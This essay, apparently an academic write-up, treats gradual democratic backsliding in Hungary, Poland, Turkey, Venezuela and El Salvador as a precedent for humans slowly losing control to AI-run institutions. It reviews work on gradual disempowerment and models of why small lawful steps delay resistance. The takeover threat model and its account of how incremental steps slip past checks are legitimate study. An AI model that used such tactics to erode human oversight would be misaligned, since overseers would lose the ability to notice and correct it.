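# Incremental democratic backsliding as a precedent for gradual loss of human control to AI

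## What democratic backsliding is and why it is compared with losing control to AI

Democratic backsliding is the weakening of a democracy's political institutions by people who already hold power in the state. During the Cold War, democracies often ended abruptly, when officers seized the government or a president suspended the constitution. Since then, the decline has more commonly been gradual. For example, an elected leader changes how judges are appointed, then tightens the broadcasting law, then rewrites the rules for registering parties. Most of these changes are lawful, and the process takes years. Elections still happen afterwards, but the leader has become much harder to check or replace.

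Democratic backsliding matters to people who think about artificial intelligence because some of them expect humanity to lose control of its institutions in a similarly slow way, as AI systems take over one function after another. It is hard to know in advance whether people would notice such a loss and correct it. Declining democracies provide cases in which people faced a slow loss of control over powerful institutions and had, at least formally, the means to reverse it.

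### What counts as backsliding

Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) supplied much of the current vocabulary for discussing backsliding. She defined it as the "state-led debilitation or elimination" of any political institution that sustains an existing democracy. This definition is broad enough to cover monarchs, presidents and generals, and both quick collapses and slow declines, so she divided backsliding into six varieties and asked which had become more common.

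Three varieties of backsliding are sudden or blatant. In a coup d'état, soldiers or other state elites illegally oust the executive. Cold War coups were typically open-ended, meaning that the new rulers did not promise to hand power back. In an executive coup, or self-coup, a freely elected leader suspends the constitution outright and takes new powers all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Election-day fraud means stuffing ballot boxes and falsifying counts. Bermeo found all three in decline. She counted five self-coups in democracies in the 1990s but only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. The probability that a democracy would face a coup attempt of any kind fell to a thirty-year low after 1995. It rose slightly at the end of the following decade but stayed well below its 1960s level. Election observers also reported less open cheating in polling stations.

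The other varieties persisted or spread. In what Bermeo calls a promissory coup, the plotters present the ouster as a defence of democracy and promise early elections. Such coups made up 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 and 85 percent afterwards, though successful coups had become less likely overall. In strategic election manipulation, incumbents act long before polling day to keep rivals off the ballot, hamper voter registration or pack the electoral commission, and they rarely break the law in an obvious way. Executive aggrandizement, the form that matters most for the comparison with AI, occurs when elected executives weaken the checks on their power one by one, through institutional changes that make it harder for opponents to challenge them.

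Executive aggrandizement is slower than a coup, and the same person stays in charge throughout. Bermeo considers its legal form its defining feature. Each change is either put to some sort of vote or decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the product of a democratic mandate. Unlike a self-coup, which openly breaks the constitution, aggrandizement works through referendums, parliamentary majorities and constitutional assemblies, so anyone who objects has to argue against a measure that passed a vote.

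Bermeo attributes the shift towards slower methods to incentives. Donors now cut aid after an illegal ouster, and she cites strong evidence that these sanctions have reduced the number of coups. International monitors made crude fraud riskier, and politicians may have responded by cheating in the months before the vote instead, although Bermeo notes that the political scientist Judith Kelley rejects that explanation. If Bermeo is right, the slow methods spread partly because they avoid the alarm that fast ones cause. Political Wire's *We're Not in Hungary Anymore* (2025) quotes the economist Paul Krugman making a similar point about Hungary. He argued that the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, moved gradually partly because too overt a power grab might have provoked the rest of the European Union.

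A definition built on small lawful changes is hard to apply because ordinary politics consists of small lawful changes too. Governments everywhere amend electoral laws and quarrel over executive privilege. Waldner and Lust (2018), in *Unwelcome Change*, treat backsliding as a series of incremental actions, possibly with gaps between them, and propose a rule for telling it apart from hard-fought reform. A case counts as backsliding only if at least two of three things deteriorate: competition (how open elections are to challengers), participation (who can take part) and accountability (whether officials must justify what they do, and whether anyone can punish them). A government that redraws districts in its own favour makes elections less competitive, but under this rule it is not backsliding unless it also weakens participation or accountability, for example by stripping the audit office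 of the power to sanction ministers.

The rule is hard to apply to data. Waldner and Lust report a review that found only five of thirteen datasets on political regimes fit for measuring backsliding. Even those five differ, with one recording a move toward autocracy in about 2.5 percent of its cases and another in about 11 percent. Indicators of backsliding have an average correlation of only 0.33 with one another, compared with about 0.85 for indicators of regime type. Any count of how often backsliding occurs, or how often it ends well, therefore depends a good deal on the index used.

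Accountability runs in two directions. Horizontal accountability is the check that other public bodies, such as courts, legislatures and auditors, place on the executive. Turkey's government removed one such check with a law that, Bermeo reports, let the National Intelligence Organization collect documents and data from any entity without judicial permission or review. Vertical accountability is the check that citizens exercise, mainly through elections and a free press. Hungarian voters exercised it in 2026 when they ended Orbán's sixteen years in power, even though Hungary had become an electoral autocracy in 2019, according to Khalil, Woodrow and Paterson in *Anti-democratic actors consolidate power*. An electoral autocracy holds elections, but on terms too unequal to count as democratic.

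### A slow loss of control to AI

In most accounts of humans losing control to AI, a very capable system, or several acting together, quickly outmanoeuvres people and their institutions, much as in a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, described a slower route called gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without human participation. Both reasons weaken as AI takes over labour and thinking. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, as long as machines become the more competitive choice for one role after another. Losses of human influence in one domain then spread to others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn affect the economy. Kulveit and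 colleagues think the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible.

The natural reply is that slow change leaves time to respond. People who lose influence over a decade or two can see it happening, argue about it and pass laws, which people facing a takeover within days cannot. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a sociological version of this argument. He objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the feedback that counteracts it, which arises when people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. His precedents include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812, the Swing Riots against threshing machines in the 1830s and, more recently, American screenwriters who bargained and went on strike over AI. He also doubts that disempowerment would happen at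 the same pace in the United States, China and the European Union, because their institutions differ so much.

However, people can resist a loss of control without correcting it. Jedlička grants that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and he predicts a future of social conflict and branching paths but does not promise that people would regain control.

The longer version of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, considers whether people would notice that they were losing control, and argues that as AI displaces people, it damages their means of responding. The feedback that used to protect human influence breaks down, and states may at the same time gain new power over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for citizens to coordinate. Giving everyone a loyal AI representative might not be enough either. Some commenters under Zvi's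 *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thought that this would go a long way towards solving the problem, but a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied that even fully aligned representatives would not necessarily solve collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also warns that subtle decreases in human control may escape notice until people have already ceded their authority.

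So the two sides disagree about how people respond to slow losses. There are many completed cases of democratic backsliding to study, but none yet of losing control to AI. Citizens of the backsliding countries had years to react, and they had courts, opposition parties, newspapers and elections, which exist in large part to correct those in power. How often they succeeded helps us judge the reply that slowness gives people time to respond.

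Some writers make a different argument, that AI will cause more backsliding. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) argues that rulers historically shared power partly because they needed mass armies and an educated workforce, and that large-scale automation would remove both reasons. That may well be right, but it is a prediction about how AI will affect democracies. The argument from backsliding uses the record of democracies as evidence about people, so its strength does not depend on whether AI influences elections.

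### The argument from backsliding

The argument has five premises. Premises 1 to 4 are about democracies, and premise 5 extends them to AI-run institutions, meaning organisations in which AI systems make or prepare most of the important decisions, even if people remain formally in charge.

1. Leaders can remove the checks on their power by steps that are each defensible.
2. Those able to stop them mostly fail to do so in time.
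3. Gradualness is a cause of that failure.
4. Lost checks are hard to restore.
5. AI-run institutions share the features that produce 1 to 4.

If all five premises are true, people will probably also fail to correct a gradual loss of control to AI-run institutions before it becomes hard to undo. This conclusion is only probable because it is drawn from precedent, and any of the premises could be false.

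In Premise 1, "defensible" has to mean more than "defended", since every leader offers some justification. A fair test is whether established democracies have the same rule, or could adopt it without much alarm. Bermeo points out that these countries routinely change their laws on elections, communications and associations. The premise would be weaker if case histories showed that leaders could never get far enough with such measures alone, and at some decisive point had to break the law openly.

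Evidence that courts, parties or voters stopped many attempts at backsliding early would count strongly against premise 2. Such attempts are easy to miss because a bill that dies in committee may never affect a country's score on a democracy index. A dataset of declines could therefore make the defenders of democracy look less successful than they are. The premise also depends heavily on what counts as "in time". Hungarians removed Orbán after sixteen years, and someone who considers that a success will judge the premise differently from someone who considers it a late rescue.

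Premise 3 is probably the hardest to test, because leaders do not choose their pace at random. Bermeo gives two reasons to believe it. Changes to district boundaries or electoral commissions can seem too arcane to bring out a crowd, and a gradual decline often lacks the kind of event that sets off a protest movement. But she also observes that executive aggrandizement takes place where a majority already supports it and the opposition is already weak. Perhaps resistance fails because the leader is popular, and it would have failed just as badly against a quick move. The premise would be weakened if equally popular leaders who moved fast met no more resistance, or if people in experiments objected no more strongly to a set of violations delivered at once than to the same set spread out over time.

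Even then, part of the argument would still hold. Showing that people had time and did not manage to use it is enough to answer the claim that slowness gives people time. Premise 3 is the stronger claim that the slowness itself did some of the damage.

Successful repair would be evidence against premise 4, for example if a new government rebuilt independent courts and a free press within a term or two without bending the rules itself. Bermeo considers today's mix of backsliding easier to reverse than the mix of the past, so her view does not support the argument on this point.

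Premise 5 would fail if backsliding turned out to depend on something that AI-run institutions lack. The obvious candidate is an ambitious leader with a loyal following, since gradual disempowerment requires no schemer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) finds a resemblance in the decisions themselves. Each may be reasonable while together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions, and people can keep formal authority after losing real influence. Who gains may differ, though. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a government in a democracy can strengthen its control at the people's expense, but several parties can also lose control at the same time. The paper cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so a failure in these services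 could affect many companies at once. It is not obvious whether a loss without a clear winner would be easier or harder to correct than Hungary's. There would be no leader like Orbán to cling to office or be voted out, though Jedlička thinks that the firms and workers who depend on AI could form a powerful bloc in its defence.

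## How elected leaders remove checks one lawful step at a time

Premise 1 is that leaders can remove the checks on their power through steps that are each defensible. Hungary is the best test case because Viktor Orbán's governments rebuilt nearly every public institution after 2010 and almost always had the votes to do so legally. The question is whether each change would have looked acceptable in an established democracy.

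### Hungary from 2010 to 2022

Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats in parliament in 2010, as the Princeton scholar Kim Lane Scheppele reports in *Autocratic Legalism* (2018). The extra seats came from an election law that Fidesz had inherited. They gave Fidesz the two-thirds majority it needed to change any part of the constitution with one vote in Hungary's single-chamber parliament. Many other countries also require the consent of a second chamber, a referendum, or an election between two parliamentary votes.

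The government used this power at once. In the 2016 draft *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order*, Scheppele counts twelve amendments to the old constitution within about a year. One changed how parliament nominated constitutional judges. Each parliamentary party had previously held one seat on the nominating committee, so a government needed some support from its opponents. After the amendment, seats were allocated by the parties' strength in parliament, and Fidesz could choose every new judge alone. The change is easy to defend, because in the United States a president and a bare majority of the Senate can also fill Supreme Court seats without any opposition votes.

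The government also added judges to the Constitutional Court while allowing individuals to complain to the court that the state had violated their rights. These complaints would increase the court's workload, so the extra judges had a plausible purpose. Scheppele notes that critics could not tell whether the government was packing the court or giving it resources it badly needed. Even with the extra judges, Fidesz took three years to gain control of the court.

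Another of the twelve amendments is much harder to defend. The old constitution required four-fifths of parliament to agree on the procedure for writing a new one. Fidesz lacked four-fifths but had the two-thirds it needed to delete this clause, and did so. The deletion was lawful because nobody had thought to protect the clause itself from a two-thirds vote, but the only purpose of such a rule is to stop one party from writing a constitution alone.

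The government then turned to the ordinary judges, lowering their retirement age from 70 to 62 with effect from 2012. It gave a respectable reason, that this would bring judges into line with other public employees. But Hungarian judges were promoted largely by seniority, so the oldest held the leading posts, and according to Scheppele the forced retirements opened up nearly half of the presidencies of the lower courts. Both the Constitutional Court and the European Union's Court of Justice ruled against the measure in 2012, but by then other judges had taken over many of the posts.

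Parliament adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, on 18 April 2011, and it took effect the following January. The Council of Europe's *Hungary* records that only the governing coalition voted for it. Fidesz had not mentioned constitutional reform in its election campaign. Afterwards, it justified the project by calling the election a "constitutional revolution" in which the nation had regained the right to determine its own affairs. The new order reorganised the courts, the central bank, the election commission and the ombudsmen's offices. In many cases the government removed officials before their terms ended and gave their successors longer terms. Dozens of subjects came under "cardinal laws", which a later parliament could change only with the votes of two-thirds of the members present.

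Most foreign critics objected to how Fidesz had made the constitution. Scheppele quotes the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers, which regretted the lack of transparency, the poor dialogue with the opposition and the very tight timetable. The European Parliament and the US State Department made similar complaints. Scheppele says almost no one criticised most of the substance, because the government's lawyers could point to another democracy with each feature. For example, other members of the European Union also have single-chamber parliaments. Hungary abolished the *actio popularis*, a petition that let anyone challenge a law before the Constitutional Court. The Venice Commission regretted this but conceded that no European standard required such a petition.

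Her account somewhat understates the criticism of the substance. The Orange Files' *Venice Commission Criticism of the Fundamental Law and the Fourth Amendment* lists the commission's objection that too many subjects needed a two-thirds vote. TASZ, a Hungarian civil liberties group, warned that these laws could cement the government's decisions on tax, and it also objected to the limits on the Constitutional Court's power to review laws. *Continuity with Deficiencies*, a paper by legal scholars, instead stressed how much the new text kept from the old democratic constitution. The criticism caused the government little trouble. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *The case of the Hungarian Government with the Venice Commission* (2011) reports that there was no meaningful debate in Hungary on the commission's opinion. The Orange Files also reports that in June 2013 the Council of Europe's assembly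 voted against formally monitoring the country, despite "serious and sustained concerns".

Fidesz had already replaced the media regulator in 2010. Parliament elected the members of a new Media Council for nine years, longer than two parliamentary terms, and all the first members were Fidesz nominees. When critics including the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and several Hungarian newspapers objected, the government said that other EU countries had equivalent rules. Parliaments elsewhere do appoint broadcasting regulators, but it is harder to find a council whose members were all nominated by one party and serve longer than the government's own term.

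The new election law had a popular justification, a smaller and cheaper parliament. It cut the number of seats by about half, so the whole country needed new districts, and the governing party drew them. OSCE observers reported that international organisations and several people they met in Hungary criticised the process as lacking transparency, independence and consultation. Scheppele writes that the rules disenfranchised nearly half a million voters and added a different half million to the rolls. In 2014 Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority with a smaller share of the vote than in 2010.

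In 2018, the owners of more than 400 pro-government media outlets in Hungary gave them to a single foundation. The government declared the merger to be of strategic national importance, which kept the competition authority from reviewing it. Press-freedom groups protested. Other governments sometimes allow mergers on public-interest grounds, as Britain did for two large banks in 2008, but saving a bank in a financial crisis is a better reason than any Hungary's government had. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), about 80 percent of the country's media came under direct or indirect government control during Orbán's sixteen years in power.

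Rule by decree in Hungary began in March 2020, when many democracies were adopting emergency powers for the pandemic. Parliament let the government issue decrees with very little oversight. In May 2022, the government cited the war in neighbouring Ukraine to justify a new emergency regime, which replaced the first. Human Rights Watch objects that the government used its powers on matters unrelated to the emergencies, including taxation and public administration. A later decree, from February 2026, ordered courts to terminate lawsuits that municipalities had brought against a tax.

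The Hungarian record therefore supports premise 1 unevenly. The appointment rule for constitutional judges, the added judges and the smaller parliament each have a respectable counterpart. The deleted four-fifths clause does not, and the retirement age seemed to have one only until courts examined it. By the time the government was ordering courts to drop cases, it no longer needed its measures to look as ordinary as they had in 2010.

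### Sound rules that do harm together

Scheppele calls Orbán's method autocratic legalism, meaning that a leader uses an electoral mandate together with constitutional and legal change to serve an illiberal agenda. She took the phrase from the political scientist Javier Corrales, who used it for Hugo Chávez's rule in Venezuela. Corrales described how Chávez had parliament pass laws that gave him new powers, reinterpreted existing laws to suit his goals, and didn't enforce laws that stood in his way. Scheppele puts more weight on the deliberate making of new law.

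Scheppele's definition depends partly on what the leader wants, which is hard to prove early enough to make a difference. A government may pass the same bill to reform a slow court or to capture an independent one. She advises watching for a sustained attack on several institutions that check the leader. This is sensible, but it means waiting until the leader has taken several steps.

In *Stealth Authoritarianism* (2015), the legal scholar Ozan Varol defines the term as the use of a democracy's legal mechanisms to keep power. Politicians sue journalists for libel instead of jailing them, which makes criticism expensive. They prosecute opponents for ordinary crimes and use surveillance laws, adopted against terrorism or organised crime, to gather material for blackmail. They may also pass some real democratic reforms to deflect attention. Varol applies the term to practices rather than whole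 regimes and finds examples in the United States as well. This helps in spotting trouble early, but it also means that a single instance is weak evidence of where a country is heading.

Varol thinks that efforts to promote democracy abroad have made these tactics safer for governments to use. Foreign monitors focused on open repression and fraud, so a government that avoided both could cite their approval as evidence of good conduct. He also grants that legal manipulation does less harm than violent repression and can sometimes leave room for democracy to recover.

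A government can borrow rules that each work tolerably well in some sound democracy but do harm in combination. Scheppele calls the resulting state a "Frankenstate" in *The rule of law and the Frankenstate: Why governance checklists do not work* (2013). A monitor who compares one law at a time with laws elsewhere will miss this danger.

Hungary's election law shows how this happens. Germany allows its districts to differ considerably in population, and Hungary's new districts varied by up to 25 percent. Scheppele says in a draft that this matched the German limit, although in a later essay she puts that limit at 15 percent. Either way, unequal districts do little harm in Germany, because voters elect half of the Bundestag from party lists, and the formula for allocating those seats brings each party's total in line with its national vote. Hungary copied the unequal districts without the full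 correction, and for its list seats it followed an Italian rule that rewards the winner. Scheppele writes that the combination made Hungary's system one of the most disproportionate in Europe.

A made-up country with two parties shows how much the correction matters. It has ten district seats and ten list seats. Seven districts have 90,000 voters each, and three have 120,000. The governing party draws the boundaries so that it wins 55 percent of the vote in each small district, while its opponents pile up 70 percent in each large one. It receives

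7 × 49,500 + 3 × 36,000 = 454,500 votes

out of 990,000, or 46 percent, and it wins seven of the ten districts. Under a German-style correction it gets only two list seats, which makes nine of twenty, or 45 percent. If the country instead shares out the list seats separately, in proportion to the votes, the party gets five of them. It then has twelve of twenty seats, a 60 percent majority, although most people voted for the other side. A bonus for the winner could enlarge the majority further.

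A reviewer who checked these rules one by one would find nothing unusual. Germany has unequal districts, and several democracies fill their list seats without correcting for the district results. The United States has partisan boundaries, though Scheppele points out that each state draws its own, the districts must be nearly equal in size, and courts sometimes intervene. The harm comes from adopting each rule without the safeguards that other countries pair with it, and a reviewer can see that harm only by working out how the whole system turns votes into seats.

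For premise 1, this means a step can be defensible on its own but indefensible given the steps before it. Hungary's government could honestly say that Germany had unequal districts, but Germany's election system as a whole was not like Hungary's.

### Venezuela, Turkey and Poland

After winning the presidency in 1998, Chávez called a referendum on writing a new constitution, and 81 percent of voters approved, though turnout was low. He then designed the rules for electing the assembly that would draft it, and Scheppele reports that his supporters won 95 percent of the seats with 60 percent of the vote. The new constitution abolished the senate and let the president propose constitutional amendments. Both features exist in respectable democracies, and they drew little criticism from abroad. Criticism grew in 2007, when Chávez tried to abolish his own term limit. Voters narrowly rejected that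 proposal, but in 2009, about ten years after the process began, he brought it back, extended it to other elected officials, and won.

In Turkey the order was almost the reverse. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan spent his first six years in office supporting reforms that brought the country closer to European human rights standards. He changed direction in 2010 with a package of thirty provisions, which 58 percent of voters approved. Some strengthened the rights of workers, children and women who wear headscarves. Others enlarged the Constitutional Court and let the president name fourteen of its judges. The EU, Scheppele writes, welcomed the new rights and did not comment on the rest. Some constitutional lawyers also defended the change to the court, which had repeatedly blocked the governing party's laws in the name of a secularism that the public no longer supported. In 2017 Erdoğan won a second referendum,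 by 51 to 49 percent, that abolished the office of prime minister and gave its powers to the president.

Challenging such changes in court was also difficult. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *Constitutional Judges in Emerging Autocracies* (2023) describes petitions arguing that amendments in Turkey and Hungary would tame the constitutional courts. Turkey's court had earlier developed the doctrine that a constitutional amendment can itself be unconstitutional, but Hungary's had accepted only that it could check whether parliament had followed the right procedure, leaving open whether it could judge an amendment's content.

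Poland's Law and Justice party moved fastest. It won the presidency and then parliament in 2015, and immediately targeted the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2017 it proposed a bill that would let the justice minister dismiss lower-court presidents within six months. After large protests, Poland's president vetoed two of the three judicial bills before him.

Scheppele thinks these leaders copied one another. Orbán enlarged his constitutional court and widened its jurisdiction a year after Erdoğan had done the same. Poland's plan for the lower courts targeted the same posts that Hungary had emptied by retiring judges early. In Egypt, Mohamed Morsi's government proposed lowering the retirement age for judges, as Hungary had. Chávez and Rafael Correa, who brought in a new constitution in Ecuador in 2008, may have given Orbán the idea of writing his own. Most of this evidence is resemblance and timing.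 Leaders who face the same courts might arrive at the same methods independently, and Scheppele is unsure whether advisers travelled or simply read what others had done. She later wrote in *The Diseases of Constitutional Democracy*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog, that it would be surprising if all failing democracies fell to the same legal tricks.

Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman studied sixteen instances of backsliding in Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa and the United States, and proposed three common mechanisms: political polarization, the ruler's control of the legislature, and the incremental nature of the abuses, which divides and disorients the opposition. The second mechanism bears most directly on premise 1, because a leader who controls the legislature can make a step lawful before taking it. Because the study covers only countries that did backslide, it can't be used to estimate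 how often polarized countries with dominant ruling parties kept their checks intact.

Control of the legislature also explains why leaders took different routes. In *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, Riedl, McCoy and colleagues compare fifteen countries and find that the most common route is "legislative capture", in which a disciplined party passes whatever the leader needs. Hungary, Turkey and Poland are among their six examples of it. Leaders without such a party tend to bypass the legislature with referendums, as Chávez did, or seize powers.

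Riedl and colleagues argue that legislative capture is hard to recognise at first because the early steps are changes to parliamentary procedure or party bylaws that seem innocuous. Large bills may mix harmful provisions with welcome ones, as Turkey's 2010 package did. Opponents who are unsure whether democracy is in danger are slower to unite. The danger becomes easier to see once the government passes laws that plainly suppress rights or limit the opposition, which fits events in Hungary.

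### Leaders who broke the law openly

Poland is a difficult case for premise 1 because its governing party, Law and Justice, lacked the majority to amend the constitution and so could not do what it wanted lawfully. The party did start with a fair complaint. Just before the 2015 election, the outgoing parliament had chosen five judges for the Constitutional Tribunal, two of them for seats that were not yet vacant. But the new majority elected replacements for all five, and the president swore them in. The Tribunal ruled that three of the original five had been validly elected, but the president still refused to seat them. Parliament then passed statutes that Scheppele says blatantly violated the constitution, and when the Tribunal struck them down, the government refused to publish the rulings. The Polish constitutional scholar Wojciech Sadurski called this a constitutional coup d'état.

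No established democracy has a rule that lets the government decide which judgments of its constitutional court to publish. If Law and Justice had held a two-thirds majority, as Orbán did, it could have changed the appointment rules and presented the result as a reform. The comparison suggests that a leader needs enough votes to take defensible steps, and without them must either wait or break the law.

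Turkey did some of both. Erdoğan had tried for years to get a presidential constitution but lacked the votes in parliament. After a failed military coup in July 2016, he declared a state of emergency, and the authorities arrested or dismissed tens of thousands of people. The emergency was still in force when voters narrowly approved the presidential system in 2017. A referendum is a lawful way to make that decision, but a narrow win after a purge is weak evidence that defensible steps alone would have been enough.

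A leader with enough votes to remove checks step by step may still move quickly, as happened in El Salvador. President Nayib Bukele's party and its allies held more than two-thirds of the seats in the new assembly that first met on 1 May 2021. That night, the assembly dismissed and replaced the attorney general and all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. The official justification was that the judges had obstructed the government's response to the pandemic. The constitution allows two-thirds of the assembly to remove judges, but only for causes set by law, and the chamber ruled its own dismissal unconstitutional within hours. The assembly ignored the ruling. That September, the new judges decided that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, which the constitution had until then been understood to forbid.

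In the student essay *Stealth Authoritarianism in El Salvador*, Maldonado (2026) counts Bukele's government as an example of Varol's theory because the government uses judicial review and electoral laws to keep power. That description fits the September ruling well, but not the events of that night in May, which were public and fast, and which the judges immediately declared illegal.

Bukele was extremely popular and met no resistance strong enough to reverse the dismissals. His case is consistent with premise 1, which is only that leaders can proceed by defensible steps, and Orbán got far with steps that were mostly defensible. But it raises doubt about how much their defensibility helped him. If a popular president can replace a country's top judges in one night, Orbán's majority may have done more to weaken opposition than his careful legal work did.

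## Why opponents and courts hesitate at each step

Premise 2 is that the people who could stop a leader mostly fail to do so in time. Some never try, because they approve of what he is doing or care more about his policies than about the rules he breaks. But judges, opposition politicians and citizens who want to defend democracy often hesitate. They may not know what the leader intends, and those who feel sure may still disagree about when to act.

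### Why opponents need each other

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast treats limits on government as a coordination problem. His model has a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler needs the support of only one group to stay in power, so a challenge succeeds only if both take part. Any group that challenges the ruler incurs losses, and one that does so alone also suffers the violation it was trying to stop.

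Some made-up numbers show why small violations can be harder to resist than large ones. Suppose that a challenge costs a group 1, that the violation costs each group *h*, and that the other group joins in with probability *p*. A group that stays quiet loses *h*. A group that challenges loses 1 for certain, and loses *h* as well if the other group stays at home. Challenging is worthwhile only if

1 + (1 − *p*)*h* < *h*, which simplifies to *p* > 1/*h*.

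If the violation does 5 units of harm, a group needs to be only 20 percent confident that the other will join a challenge. If the ruler divides it into four steps that each do 1.25 units of harm, the group needs to be 80 percent confident at every step. A step that does less than 1 unit of harm is not worth challenging at all. The groups can avoid this trap by treating each step as part of a larger plan, but only if they know the plan exists.

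The ruler can also violate the rights of one group while keeping the other's support. Weingast's historical example is seventeenth-century England, where the Crown moved against the Whigs with the help of the Tories. The two parties united against James II only after he turned on the Tories as well. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 then listed things a monarch could not do.

A list like this helps because citizens disagree about which government actions are violations and which are overdue reforms. When the limits are explicit, people can see that the ruler has crossed one, and they can expect everyone else to see it too. Orbán's opponents in Hungary rarely had this advantage, because most of his measures looked ordinary and nobody could count on others to treat any particular one as the moment to act.

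A clear limit is not enough to produce resistance, though. When El Salvador's assembly defied the judges it had dismissed, it met little resistance. Clear limits help people who already want to resist act together, but most Salvadorans seem not to have wanted to resist.

### A would-be autocrat who acts like a reformer

People who would resist an autocrat first have to recognise one. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models a government whose reform might later allow it to violate the rule of law. Citizens see the reform and must decide whether to replace the government without knowing what it ultimately wants. The model's main implication is that citizens who firmly oppose authoritarian rule can still bring about backsliding by supporting a government.

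*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) sets out an earlier version of the model step by step. The leader is either an ideologue, who wants reform only for the policies it makes possible, or a closet autocrat, who also wants power for its own sake. Both want policy to be as extreme as possible, and a larger reform lets them move it further. Voters want some change, but less than the leader does. If they replace him, the challenger keeps the old policy.

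In this version losses grow with the square of the distance from what voters want, so their limit is easy to work out. Let *r* be the size of the reform, *b* the amount of change that voters want, and *α* the probability that the leader is an autocrat. Either type of leader will use the reform in full. Keeping him therefore costs voters (*r* − *b*)² in unwanted policy, plus an expected *αr*² from the risk of autocracy. Replacing him costs *b*², because nothing changes. When the reform tells voters nothing about the leader's type, they keep him as long as

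(*r* − *b*)² + *αr*² ≤ *b*², or *r* ≤ 2*b*/(1 + *α*).

Voters who want a change of 0.3 would accept a reform of 0.6 from a leader they trusted completely. They would accept about 0.55 if they thought there was a 10 percent chance that he was an autocrat, and 0.4 if they put the chance at 50 percent. Doubt makes them stricter, but they will always accept some reform. An autocrat can win re-election by proposing exactly the reform that an ideologue would propose. Voters could protect themselves by keeping only leaders who propose very modest reforms, but they would give up some of the change they wanted.

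Grillo and colleagues argue that citizens of established democracies tend to think an autocrat is unlikely to come to power, so they allow larger reforms. This makes them more vulnerable if they are wrong.

*Transitional justice and authoritarian backsliding* (Nalepa, 2020) applied the model to Poland. After communism ended, parliament passed laws to screen judges for collaboration with the secret police, but the Constitutional Tribunal struck them down. So when Law and Justice began replacing judges after 2015, it could say it was finishing a job earlier governments had left undone. In 2018, protesters at the Gdańsk shipyard interrupted President Andrzej Duda with chants of "Constitution". He replied that most people on the coast felt threatened by Supreme Court judges who had sentenced members of the opposition under martial law. Either a sincere anti-communist or an autocrat looking for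 an excuse could have given this answer.

Nalepa finds in Polish surveys that people could be strongly committed to the rule of law and still approve of the party, especially if they saw court reform as part of coming to terms with communism. A survey experiment in Poland by Chiopris and colleagues also supports the model. But Nalepa's data also show the polarization required by a rival theory, which holds that voters recognise an autocrat and choose him anyway. And the model fits the party's talk of communist judges better than its refusal to publish the Tribunal's rulings, which is much harder to explain as sincere reform.

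### How quickly small steps add up as evidence

A made-up example shows how much observers could learn from a series of small steps. Suppose that 10 percent of new leaders are would-be autocrats and the rest are sincere reformers. Whenever an opportunity arises, such as a court vacancy, a would-be autocrat takes a small step that weakens a check on his power. A reformer takes the same step 80 percent of the time. Under Bayes' rule, observers should multiply the odds that the leader is a would-be autocrat by 1/0.8, or 1.25, after each step. The odds start at 1 to 9, so after *n* steps they are 1.25ⁿ/9.

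The first step raises the probability that the leader is an autocrat from 10 percent to only 12 percent. The probability reaches about 25 percent after five steps and passes 50 percent only at the tenth. A single gross breach that is 20 times as likely to come from an autocrat as from a reformer, such as openly defying a court, would raise it from 10 to 69 percent at once.

In this example, small steps delay recognition but do not prevent it. The delay matters because ten steps may take several years, during which opponents may lose some of their means to resist. People who agree on the evidence can still disagree about when to act, because they weigh false alarms against missed autocrats differently. Someone who thinks that overlooking an autocrat is three times as bad as raising a false alarm should act when the probability reaches 25 percent, at the fifth step. Someone who considers the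 two mistakes equally bad should wait for 50 percent, at the tenth.

People also start with different suspicions. The table repeats the calculation for a trusting, an average and a suspicious observer.

| Initial probability of an autocrat | After five small steps | Step at which it passes 50 percent | After one gross breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 14 percent | 14th | 51 percent |
| 10 percent | 25 percent | 10th | 69 percent |
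| 20 percent | 43 percent | 7th | 83 percent |

When the leader takes small steps, the trusting observer needs twice as long as the suspicious one to conclude that the leader is probably an autocrat. After the gross breach, all three observers think so on the same day, each putting the probability above 50 percent. That simultaneous agreement is much of what Weingast's two groups need to act together.

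The example makes the observers' task too easy in some ways. They learn only because the autocrat takes the steps more often than a reformer would. If he held back one time in ten, ten steps in a row would raise the probability that he is an autocrat to only about 27 percent, and if he took the steps exactly as often as a reformer, they would learn nothing. The calculation also treats each step as separate evidence. A reformer who wants to overhaul the courts may take all ten steps as part of one programme, and the tenth would then add little evidence to the first.

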